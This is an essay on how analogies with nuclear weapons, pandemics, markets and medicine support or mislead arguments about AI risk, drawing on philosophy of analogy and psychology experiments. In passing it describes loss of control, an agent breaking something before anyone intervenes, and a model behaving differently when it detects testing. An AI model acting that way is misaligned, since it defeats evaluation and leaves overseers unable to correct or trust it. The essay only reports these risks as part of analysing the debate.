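# When analogies with war, markets and epidemics mislead arguments about AI risk

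## What is an argument by analogy, and how does the AI risk debate use it?

An argument by analogy starts from a resemblance between two things and concludes that something true of one is also true of the other. Such arguments are common in debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), because many of those dangers lie in the future and there is no earlier case of the same technology to study. Researchers, politicians and company heads have compared AI with nuclear weapons, pandemics, corporations and financial crises, and have usually offered advice along with the comparison. Philosophers call the familiar thing the source and the less familiar thing the target. Concluding that the target shares a feature of the source is called a transfer.

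### The risks in dispute

"AI risk" covers several dangers that work in different ways. One is misuse, in which someone sets out to do harm with an AI system, for instance by using it to write malware or to get help with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

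AI can cause accidents without any intent to harm, such as when a model invents a fact and a doctor relies on it, or when an agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breaks something before anyone can step in.

Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The experts judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks and says the conditions that could trigger them are not well enough understood.

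Dangerous competition is mainly a cause of other harms. Firms or states that fear falling behind may cut their testing short, which makes misuse, accidents and loss of control more likely.

A comparison that suits one of these dangers can be useless for another. For example, a corporation that pursues profit against the public interest partly illustrates loss of control, but it doesn't illustrate how a terrorist might use a chatbot.

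### Source, target and the further feature

The standard form of the argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), has two premises and a conclusion:

1. S resembles T in ways that people already know about.
2. Besides these, S has another feature, Q.
3. So T has Q as well, or something close to it.

S is the source and T the target. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the argument gives the conclusion at most some support, and how much varies enormously. The support is strong when engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure from water running through a system of pipes, because the equations for the two problems match. It is much weaker in an argument the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. He noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that they turn on an axis,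 and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants too.

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such a comparison. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy is the list of facts about the source that may or may not turn out to have a counterpart in the target. Q always belongs to the neutral analogy, because if people already knew whether T had Q, they would not need the argument.

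In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse put all this into a table with two columns, one for each domain. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between an item in the source and its counterpart in the target. Vertical relations connect the items within one column, typically as cause and effect. Reid's horizontal relations were fine, but he had no good reason to think there was a vertical relation in which a moon, or rotation on an axis, makes the Earth habitable. When a vertical relation does produce Q in the source, it is the mechanism of the argument, and a difference that stops it from working in the target is a critical difference.

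### Nuclear weapons and AI in two columns

The nuclear comparison is the obvious one to try in Hesse's table. It was still disputed in the autumn of 2026. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recommended drawing lessons about AI from Cold War thinking. Eight days later, Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. The political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of the entries below come from the similarities and differences she collected. The contrast between rare materials and cheap copies comes from *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025).

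| | Nuclear weapons (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Grew out of a scientific breakthrough | Grew out of a scientific breakthrough |
| Positive | Fission has peaceful and military uses | The same model can help design a drug or a pathogen |
| Positive | Great powers compete for an advantage | Great powers compete for an advantage |
| Negative | A narrow class of weapon | A general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy |
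| Negative | Requires rare materials and complex plants | Software, which spreads cheaply once a developer releases the model |
| Negative | States controlled the early development | Private companies lead the development |
| Negative | Hiroshima showed governments the danger | Governments and experts disagree about the danger |
| Neutral | Can cause a global catastrophe | Disputed |
| Inferred (Q) | International inspectors can check what states do with nuclear material | International inspectors could check what developers do with AI? |

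Whether AI could cause a global catastrophe is a large part of what the debate is about, so entering the row on global catastrophe under "positive" assumes the answer. Hatz found that scholars often rest the whole comparison on the size of the possible harm, as if it were a known similarity.

The table is useful mainly when read down the columns. Nuclear inspection works because it tracks material that is scarce and tangible, and this feature falls in one of the negative rows, where AI differs from nuclear weapons. An argument from nuclear inspectors to AI inspectors therefore fails as it stands, and adding more similarities to the positive rows would not fix it. Some researchers try to repair the argument by proposing that inspectors track advanced computer chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The repaired argument depends on facts about chips, not on the general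 resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons.

A different conclusion drawn from the same two columns holds up better. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is among the 43 in the review, studied how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He argued that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak at a similar rate, that rival teams would stay close behind, and that a leading project could not count on a pause at the end for safety work. His argument depends on espionage between rivals, so the difference between uranium, a rare metal, and software does not weaken it. Ord may still be wrong, since he reasons from one program in one war.

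### What an analogy is for

How much similarity an analogy needs depends on what it is used for. Explanation requires the least. For example, a speaker might compare a published AI model to a published recipe to explain that the publisher cannot take the model back. The comparison succeeds if listeners understand that point, and the speaker draws no further conclusion from the similarity.

An analogy can also show that a possibility deserves investigation. Darwin said that his comparison between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against a large number of facts. Philosophers sometimes call a claim "plausible" when it has passed a first screening of this kind. A few relevant similarities are enough for that, provided that no known fact rules the idea out.

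Raising the probability of a claim takes more. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's and made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also dull pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. Chemical structure could produce both effects, so the vertical relation was a reasonable bet before the tests began. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. That rule is generous, and the added probability may be very small, as Reid's example of the planets shows.

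The most demanding use of an analogy is to recommend a policy. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international organization that could inspect AI systems and restrict their use, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. To support such a proposal by analogy, one has to show that the policy worked in the source, that whatever made it work is present in the target, and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The IAEA analogy may fail the first of these tests, since several of the scholars in the review point to the agency's troubles with enforcement.

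Hatz thinks critics of the nuclear analogy overlook its less demanding uses. Many of the works she reviewed borrow vocabulary from nuclear strategy, look for mistakes to avoid, or use the bold proposals of the 1940s to get bold proposals about AI considered. She is right that none of these uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. But a warning from history still applies a lesson from one case to another. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The argument is that rivals will likewise reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That follows only if today's rivals would react for the same reason. They probably would, but anyone making the argument has to give reasons to think so.

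### Two readings of one sentence

The best-known comparison in the AI risk debate comes from the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. It called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists.

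Taken literally, the sentence puts AI on a short list of problems that deserve serious effort. It doesn't imply that those problems resemble each other. A homeowner can insure against both fire and burglary without believing that the two work the same way.

Readers can also easily take the AI extinction statement as a claim that AI resembles nuclear war or a pandemic, and its organizers encouraged this reading. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the text the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb. Fortune (2023) reported that experts saw threats to human survival "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics. These claims are about the size of the danger, but they make it easy to assume that AI is dangerous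 in the same way as a bomb or a virus and that the same remedies would help, which is a much stronger claim.

The signatories did not all understand the statement in the same way. Two days after it was published, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had signed because of the comparison. He thought AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and he considered putting as much effort into it as into future pandemics a very low bar. He added that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

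Defending the ranking requires estimates of how likely and how bad the outcome is, how soon it might come, and what effort could achieve. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) attacked it on those grounds. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In 2023 a pandemic was still under way, and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Runaway AI looked less pressing to them because they thought most of the signatories themselves believed it was a way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. AI progress since then may well weaken that last point, but it has no bearing on whether AI works like a virus. That claim requires a shared mechanism, and a person could accept the ranking and still find that no pandemic policy applies to AI.

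### Fifty-five analogies

Bombs and viruses are only two of the things to which people have likened AI. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and policy, collected 55 comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, and noted what each of them brings to a policymaker's attention. He sorted them into five groups:

- essence, or what AI is (a brain, an alien, a field of science)
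- operation, or how it works (an optimization process, "autocomplete on steroids")
- relation, or how people stand toward it (a tool, an animal, a slave)
- function, or what people can use it for (a weapon, a companion, the new electricity)
- impact, or its unintended effects (a pollutant, a source of unforeseen risks)

Some of these analogies suggest opposing policies. If AI is a field of science, the natural concern is to protect openness and the freedom to publish. Seeing it as a weapon makes publication look like proliferation, so the natural concern becomes keeping dangerous results out of the wrong hands. The comparison with electricity draws attention to AI's use across every industry and to who gains from it. AI has something in common with all three, so choosing one analogy does little to settle which policy is right. Other analogies differ in what they imply people can know about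 AI. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts the "black box", which suggests that nobody can understand how a system works, with the "organism", whose development and mechanism scientists can study.

Maas traces the effect of metaphors on internet policy and in the courts, and writes that a metaphor cannot in some sense be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right when a metaphor is used to explain something, but a prediction drawn from one can turn out false. An example is the inference, from the comparison with electricity, that AI will never escape its operators' control.

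An analogy is sweeping when people draw many conclusions at once from one overall resemblance. "AI is the new nuclear weapon" is the standard example. A listener who accepts it may conclude that there is an arms race, that deterrence will keep the peace, that the government should run a secret project, and that an international agency could inspect the results. Each conclusion depends on a different mechanism, and some come from separate parts of nuclear history. One lesson in Hatz's review, that developers should have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, comes from the regulation of nuclear power, not nuclear weapons.

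A broad analogy can be sound. The engineers who compared circuits to water pipes could transfer every result that followed from the shared equations. Nobody has equations like that for AI and the bomb, so each conclusion needs its own support. Jeffrey Ding's study, also in the review, uses the same history more narrowly, examining when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information, and he drew a lesson from this about sharing AI safety methods between rivals.

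## Which similarities justify carrying a conclusion from one field to another?

Nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones, although philosophers have looked for one since Aristotle. Their attempts suggest that overall likeness matters much less than whether the two things share whatever produces the feature that the argument transfers.

### Why counting similarities fails

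John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to an analogy's conclusion. This suggests judging an analogy by whether the similarities outnumber the differences. Mill partly adopted this method himself. He thought that if two well-studied things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they share any further property is 0.9. In 1956 Roy Harrod formalized the idea by treating the source's known properties as a random sample, so that if the target shares most of them, it probably shares most of the rest.

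The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why the urn is a bad model. First, nobody knows how to count properties. "Orbits the sun" could be one similarity between Earth and Mars, or several if the shape of the orbit and the cycle of seasons count separately, and the proportion of similarities changes with the choice. Second, the sample isn't random, because people who put forward an analogy pick out similarities and their critics pick out differences.

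The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample in 1964. The relation "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" (for lines, "has the same length as") among line segments. Each swan has the same color as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of line segments and their lengths. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length do so too, or even that the shared properties make this slightly more likely.

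Mill could fairly reply that his rule leaves out resemblances known to be irrelevant, but then using the rule requires deciding which resemblances are relevant, and the rule doesn't help with that. Textbook guidelines have the same problem. Under two of them, for instance, an analogy is stronger when its conclusion is modest and weaker when people know little about the two things being compared. These guidelines conflict when applied to Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found the argument "not unplausible" because Reid concluded so little, while Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the planets.

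### Hesse's three conditions

Mary Hesse, who devised the two-column table of source and target, tried in 1966 to say what makes a similarity relevant. She set three conditions for an acceptable analogy in science:

1. The two things must share observable features, of a kind that people could notice before they had a theory. Echoes and reflections are an example, since people saw that sound and light both bounce long before they could explain either. Hesse called this a material analogy.
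2. In the source, the known similarities must have a causal connection with the feature that the argument transfers, and there must be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of connection could exist in the target.
3. The essential properties and causes in the source must not be among the known differences.

The swans fail the second condition, because the logic of "same color as" doesn't cause swans to flock. So the conditions work better than counting similarities. But each condition has met objections, and the objection to the first concerns a kind of analogy common in the study of races, markets and epidemics.

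### Wires and pipes

In a formal analogy, two systems obey the same equations or have the same abstract structure. The standard example pairs Ohm's law for electric current in a wire with Poiseuille's law for fluid flow through a pipe.

| | Electric wire | Water pipe |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the flow | Voltage difference | Pressure difference |
| What flows | Electric current | Volume of water per second |
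| What holds it back | Resistance of the wire | A constant for that pipe and fluid |
| Law | Voltage difference = current × resistance | Pressure difference = flow rate × constant |

Doubling the pressure doubles the flow of water through a pipe, and doubling the voltage doubles the current through a wire. Because these relationships match, someone who has worked out how water divides between two connected pipes has also worked out how current divides between two wires with matching resistances, even though electricity doesn't look or feel like water.

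Hesse's first condition is too strict because it excludes purely formal analogies, which can be useful. She pointed out that one equation describes both the vibration of an elliptical membrane and the balance of an acrobat, and she thought this useless for prediction because the matching terms have nothing else in common. The philosopher John Norton replies in *The Material Theory of Induction* that her restriction would also count against the analogy between gravity and electrical attraction, which follow the same mathematical law and which physicists have compared with great success. Mathematicians also often rely on formal analogies.

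A formal analogy transfers only what follows from the shared equations, and only where both systems obey them. Poiseuille's law, for example, describes smooth flow. Once the water becomes turbulent, the pressure rises faster than the flow, while the current in the wire stays proportional to the voltage. The shared equations also don't cover leaks, and a cut wire doesn't spill electricity the way a cut pipe spills water.

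We have to measure a system to find out whether it obeys an equation. The Reynolds analogy, a rule used by engineers, treats the friction of a fluid in a tube and the heat it loses to the walls as results of the same process. Its modern form is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. The rule would be convenient, because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Norton reports that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Nobody could have learned that from the equation alone. Likewise, anyone who applies an equation from epidemics or arms races to AI has to show that AI behaves as the equation requires.

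### Lightning, heat and the ether

Hesse's second condition, the causal one, turns out to be too strict in one way and too lenient in another.

Requiring a known causal link between the shared properties and the inferred one is too strict, because it would have excluded Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as giving light, moving swiftly in a crooked path, passing through metals, melting them and killing animals. Sharp points attracted the electrical fluid, and Franklin wanted to know whether they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points. Although his argument looks a lot like counting similarities, it was a good one because the properties went together so regularly in the laboratory that lightning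 and the electrical fluid might well be the same thing, in which case whatever was true of one would be true of the other. Franklin still did not treat the matter as settled, and ended with "Let the experiment be made". Three years later, an iron rod near Paris drew sparks from a storm cloud.

The condition is too lenient because two famous mistakes would have satisfied it. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, scientists observed that heat flows from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid flows, and concluded that heat was a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work and back again, so its amount does change. Similarly, sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, so physicists who had established that light was a wave inferred that it also needed a medium,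 which they called the ether. They gave up the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

In both cases the causal connection in the source was real; sound, for example, does travel through a medium. Norton argues that a warning against weak analogies would not have helped an early nineteenth-century scientist, because these analogies looked strong. Hesse's third condition rules out the fluid analogy for heat, since conservation is central to the theory of fluids, but only after someone has discovered that heat isn't conserved.

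Comparing heat to a fluid helped scientists develop the theory of heat conduction, whose equations engineers still use. But the same comparison also led them to a false conclusion about what heat is.

Franklin's main advantage was that he could test his conclusion soon and cheaply, and that he asked for the test before relying on the answer. Researchers can also test some conclusions about AI this way, such as whether a particular safeguard stops people from misusing a model. They can't test a conclusion about human extinction this way, so an argument about extinction has to rely more on what people know about the mechanism.

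### Gentner's structure-mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner took a different approach to relevance in her 1983 structure-mapping theory, which separates attributes from relations. An attribute belongs to one thing, as when the sun is yellow. A relation connects two or more things, as when a planet revolves around the sun. In the old comparison between the solar system and the atom, the two share a relation, in which something small revolves around something much heavier. Their attributes don't match, because a nucleus is neither yellow nor hot.

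Relations can also connect other relations. For example, the sun's attraction causes a planet to revolve around it, so a causal relation connects the attraction and the revolving. Gentner's principle of systematicity gives more weight to relations in a connected system like this than to isolated ones. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, people pair each item in the source with one item in the target that plays the same role, and if the source system has a part that the target seems to lack, they fill in the gap. Someone who has paired planets with electrons, for example, will guess that an attraction holds the electrons too. That guess was right, although quantum mechanics later replaced the idea that electrons follow orbits.

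Gentner calls such a guess a candidate inference, and she doesn't think a good match is enough to make it true. People still have to check that it fits the rest of the pairing, doesn't contradict what they know about the target, and, if they have a goal, is relevant to that goal. She also notes that pairing things by role makes certain differences stand out. In the nuclear comparison, enriched uranium and advanced chips both play the role of "what a rival needs and may find hard to get", and pairing them naturally leads people to ask how they differ.

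The theory has a lot of support as an account of how people draw analogies, but it works less well as a standard for judging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its main counterexample from the planetary scientist Christopher McKay. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is very cold today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica better than ancient Mars does. By systematicity, the argument should be stronger for life on Mars today. It is weaker, because the extra similarity counts against the conclusion: cold makes life harder, and the microbes in Antarctica survive in spite of it.

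A defender of structure-mapping could probably repair the example by adding "cold hinders life" to the description of Antarctica. But the repair would then depend on knowledge about cold and microbes, not on the degree of structural match. For any similarity, one has to ask whether it helps produce the result or hinders it.

### Bartha's articulation model

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, thinks that Mill, Hesse and Gentner all started in the wrong place, with the resemblance between the two things. His articulation model of 2010 starts with the connection inside the source. It makes two demands:

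- Prior association: whoever makes the argument must state clearly how, in the source, the known similarities are connected with the feature to transfer. The connection can be a cause, but it can also be a proof, an explanation or a strong correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies.
- Potential for generalization: there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

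*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) explains how to check whether similarities justify carrying a conclusion from one field to another. The first step is to list the critical factors, which are the features of the source field that the conclusion depends on. The second is to identify the counterpart of each factor in the target field. The argument passes if at least one counterpart is known to be present and none is known to be absent.

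His own example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same total edge length. To judge whether that guess is reasonable, one first needs the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, the fixed perimeter makes x + y a constant, c, so the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that the area is largest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The table lists what the proof depends on.

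| What the proof about rectangles needs | Counterpart for boxes |
|---|---|
| A formula for the area: xy | A formula for the volume: xyz |
| A fixed perimeter: x + y = c | A fixed total edge length: x + y + z = c |
| A test for the largest value of a function of one variable | A similar test for functions of two variables |

Every item has a counterpart, so the guess is plausible, and it is also true. The most obvious difference between a rectangle and a box is the number of dimensions. By Bartha's method, this difference is not critical for this conclusion, because the proof uses nothing that boxes lack, though it could be critical for another. A strict reader of Hesse's third condition might wrongly reject the analogy because of the extra dimension.

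Under Bartha's model, a critical factor counts against an argument only if people know that the target lacks it. An argument therefore passes more easily when people know little about the target, which matters a great deal for a new technology. Someone who has hardly looked at how AI companies work, for example, will find few differences between an AI company and a weapons laboratory. Bartha can accept this leniency because he claims only that the conclusion of a passing argument is worth investigating. He also imagines the argument as a conversation between an advocate and a moderately skeptical critic, and a competent critic would look for the overlooked differences.

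### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

Norton thinks this series of schemes can never end, because each new scheme adds conditions to handle the counterexamples to the last one and still leaves some crucial step to intuition. In deductive logic, if A implies B and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B are about. Norton thinks analogy has no such universal rule, and that what justifies an analogical inference is always a particular fact that covers both the source and the target, which he calls the fact of analogy.

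Norton's first example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the morning sun before the plains do, and Galileo inferred that the moon had mountains as well. The inference is justified because the patterns on the moon, like those on Earth, are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Once he accepted this, he could work out the rest with geometry, including a height of about four miles for the tallest peak. The moon's similarity to the Earth hardly mattered, and Norton remarks that Galileo could have used a person's head turning toward a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

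The fact can also be a rule about what depends on what. In an example Bartha borrows, the value a buyer puts on a used car depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. Two cars that match in all six respects are then worth the same to that buyer, whatever their other similarities or differences. People debating AI seldom know of such a rule, but they can ask what the result in the source depended on.

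Norton's liquid drop example shows most clearly why an analogy doesn't have to be judged good or bad as a whole. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, and they supposed that something similar holds the nucleus together while the electric repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. In 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the comparison to explain how a uranium nucleus can split, and Niels Bohr and John Wheeler then made it quantitative. In their model, a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For the most common form of uranium the figure is a little under 36, close enough to the limit that one would expect the nucleus to split easily.

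The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed the similarities between nucleus and drop, along with some serious differences, such as that the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics while the molecules in a drop move much like ordinary small objects. They tested the model by comparing its predictions with measurements, rather than by weighing the similarities against the differences. It did well on the limit for splitting and badly on the energy levels of the nucleus. The same similarities and differences applied to both predictions, so weighing them could not have shown which prediction was accurate.

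Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal rule, and says he never meant his own model to be one. He also agrees that when an analogy turns out to be right, people nearly always end up with a fact that unites the two cases. But he objects that they often have to reason before they know that fact, and that finding it may be the purpose of the reasoning. For example, a mathematician who guesses that the cube has the largest volume does not yet have the general theorem for any number of dimensions.

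Some nineteenth-century physicists suggested that hydrogen gives off light of only certain colors for the same reason that a tuning fork gives only certain notes. If so, the frequencies of the light should stand in whole-number ratios. They looked for such ratios, but the analogy failed. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since that was the idea they wanted to explore, so by Norton's standard the inference was unwarranted. Bartha thinks the idea was worth investigating at the time, and he is surely right.

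Bartha and Norton disagree less than it first appears, because they have different uses of analogy in mind. Bartha shows that people can use an analogy to decide where to look before anyone knows a fact that covers both cases, but not that they can use it to establish what they will find. His standard is therefore enough for choosing what to investigate, but recommending a policy calls for something closer to Norton's. People can easily slip from one use to the other, for example by justifying a law with a comparison that justified a research project.

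### The extrapolator's circle

Under Norton's standard, an analogy needs facts about the target. But the target is what people don't understand, so it is unclear how they could learn anything new from the analogy.

Biologists face this problem whenever they test a substance on rats to find out what it does to people. To rely on the rats, they have to know that rats and people are alike in the ways that affect the result. But to know that, it seems, they have to know how the substance works in people, in which case they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this the extrapolator's circle in a 2008 book. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on the same problem, adds that a good account must also explain how animal studies can be informative even though animals and people always differ in relevant ways.

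Steel's solution is called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, step by step. They then compare the animal with people only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Later stages are often the most useful to compare, because an earlier difference matters only if it leads to a later one. If every path to the outcome passes through one late stage, comparing that stage alone may be enough.

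His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mold that causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. Rats, mice and people all first convert the poison into the same product, and mice do this faster. But mice are also extremely good at making the product harmless, while rats and people are not. In rat livers, the product then attaches to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers have also seen in human cells in the laboratory. The rat is therefore the better model for people, and researchers could not have learned this by asking which animal people resemble more in general.

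Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that Steel has escaped the circle. Researchers knew that people process aflatoxin as rats do only because they had studied human material, and the three argue that those studies made the rats unnecessary. This seems to go too far, because the human studies covered only some of the stages and did not follow anyone from a dose of the poison to a tumor. The rat studies connected those stages to cancer. Partial knowledge of the target, together with fuller knowledge of the source, can justify a conclusion that neither would justify alone.

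Another of their objections, that people can compare only the stages they know about, is harder to answer. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because extra heartbeats seemed to raise the risk of sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. Each step made sense, but in a trial, 4.5 percent of the patients on two of these drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2 percent of those on a placebo. The drugs had set off a further process that nobody had suspected.

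Howick and colleagues also discuss a case from public policy, which is closer to most arguments about AI. A program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave young children and their mothers extra food, health care and advice on nutrition. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children between six months and two years old. A similar project in Bangladesh achieved very little. The children's bodies presumably worked the same way in both places, but the households were run differently. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many families the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the home, so advice to mothers often did not reach the person who made the decisions. Much of the extra food also seems to have gone to other members of the family. The mechanism in Tamil Nadu had relied on mothers deciding what their children ate, a step that nobody had written down.

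Knowledge of mechanisms is more dependable as a warning against carrying a conclusion over than as support for doing so. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked well in trials on people between 18 and 65, and then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down and works less well in frail old people, so doctors had good reason to suspect trouble. One critical difference is enough to block a transfer, but supporting one takes a lot more evidence because the whole chain from cause to result has to hold in the target. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of reasoning from animals to people and finds that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanism is shared.

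Biologists have largely stopped asking whether an animal is a good model in general. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, argue that an organism is a valid model only for a particular research question, and they recommend comparing several organisms. They give the example of two strains of mice used to study Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys brain cells. Neither strain is the better model overall. The R6/2 strain suits short studies and possibly the form of the disease that begins in childhood. The zQ175 strain shows no obvious death of brain cells, but its cells gradually malfunction, so it is better for studying how the disease develops before symptoms appear.

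### Five checks

Despite their disagreements, Hesse, Bartha, Norton and Steel all focus less on overall resemblance than on how the source works and what people know about the target. The five checks below follow from that. Each is a question to answer by looking for facts, and together they do not form a rule of the kind that Norton rejects. If an argument fails one of them, the analogy does not support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. The example is the proposal that governments should make developers test AI models before release, as they make drug companies test medicines.

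1. State the exact conclusion. "AI is like medicine" is too vague to check. "Tests before release would catch most dangerous models" is specific enough, and it is a different claim from "tests would slow the industry down", which would need its own argument.

2. Name the mechanism in the source. Drug trials catch many dangerous drugs because the people in the trial take the same compound that patients will take later, for a similar purpose, and because many of the harms show up before the trial ends.

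3. Find its counterpart in the target. Testers can examine the same model that the public will use, so the compound has a counterpart. The similar purpose is harder to match, since people use a general-purpose model for things that its testers never thought of.

4. Look for critical differences. A developer can connect a model to new tools after the tests are over, which changes what it can do. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and no pill does that. Either difference could stop the mechanism from working, so someone who defends the proposal has to show that testers can deal with both.

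5. Compare rival analogies. Software companies test for security flaws before release, but they expect to miss some and keep issuing repairs for years. That comparison favors continued monitoring over a single approval. To choose between the two, ask whether the dangers of a model are mostly visible before release, as with many drugs, or mostly come to light in use, as with many security flaws. The answer may differ from one danger to another.

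## Why do weak analogies persuade people?

The five checks take time and knowledge, so someone who hears an analogy in a speech will rarely go through them. Psychology experiments suggest that people seldom find a useful comparison by themselves but readily apply one they are given, even when it fits badly. This evidence ranges from solid to shaky, and most of it comes from experiments on students.

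### The general and the tumor

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students at the University of Michigan a medical puzzle. A patient will die unless a doctor destroys his stomach tumor, but the doctor cannot operate. A ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

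In an experiment with 143 students, some first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a whole army would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down many roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. Of the students who read no story, 8 percent thought of the converging rays, compared with 76 percent of those who read the story and a note that it might contain a hint.

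The hint mattered a great deal. In another experiment, students memorized the general's story along with two unrelated ones before they saw the puzzle. Of the 12 who then got a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with only 3 of the 15 who got no hint, although both groups remembered the story equally well. These groups are small, but the pattern has held up. Across the 1980 experiments and a second series from 1983, about 10 percent of people solved the puzzle unaided, about 30 percent solved it after reading the story, and roughly another 50 percent solved it once they got the hint (Pedone et al., 2001). Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint helped. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people make such connections unprompted much less often when the two cases come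 from different fields and look different on the surface.

A speaker who says that AI is like a nuclear weapon gives the audience a hint like the one in the experiments. The listeners no longer have to notice a similarity, only apply it, which people find easy. The hint in the experiments pointed to a good analogy, but a speaker's hint may not.

Gick and Holyoak also tried stories that fit the puzzle badly. In one, the general has to stage a parade that the whole country can see, so he sends his soldiers down many roads. There is no target to destroy and nothing that a large force would damage, so his reason for dividing the army doesn't apply to the puzzle. Even so, 49 percent of the students who read this story copied his solution and came up with the converging rays, which happened to work.

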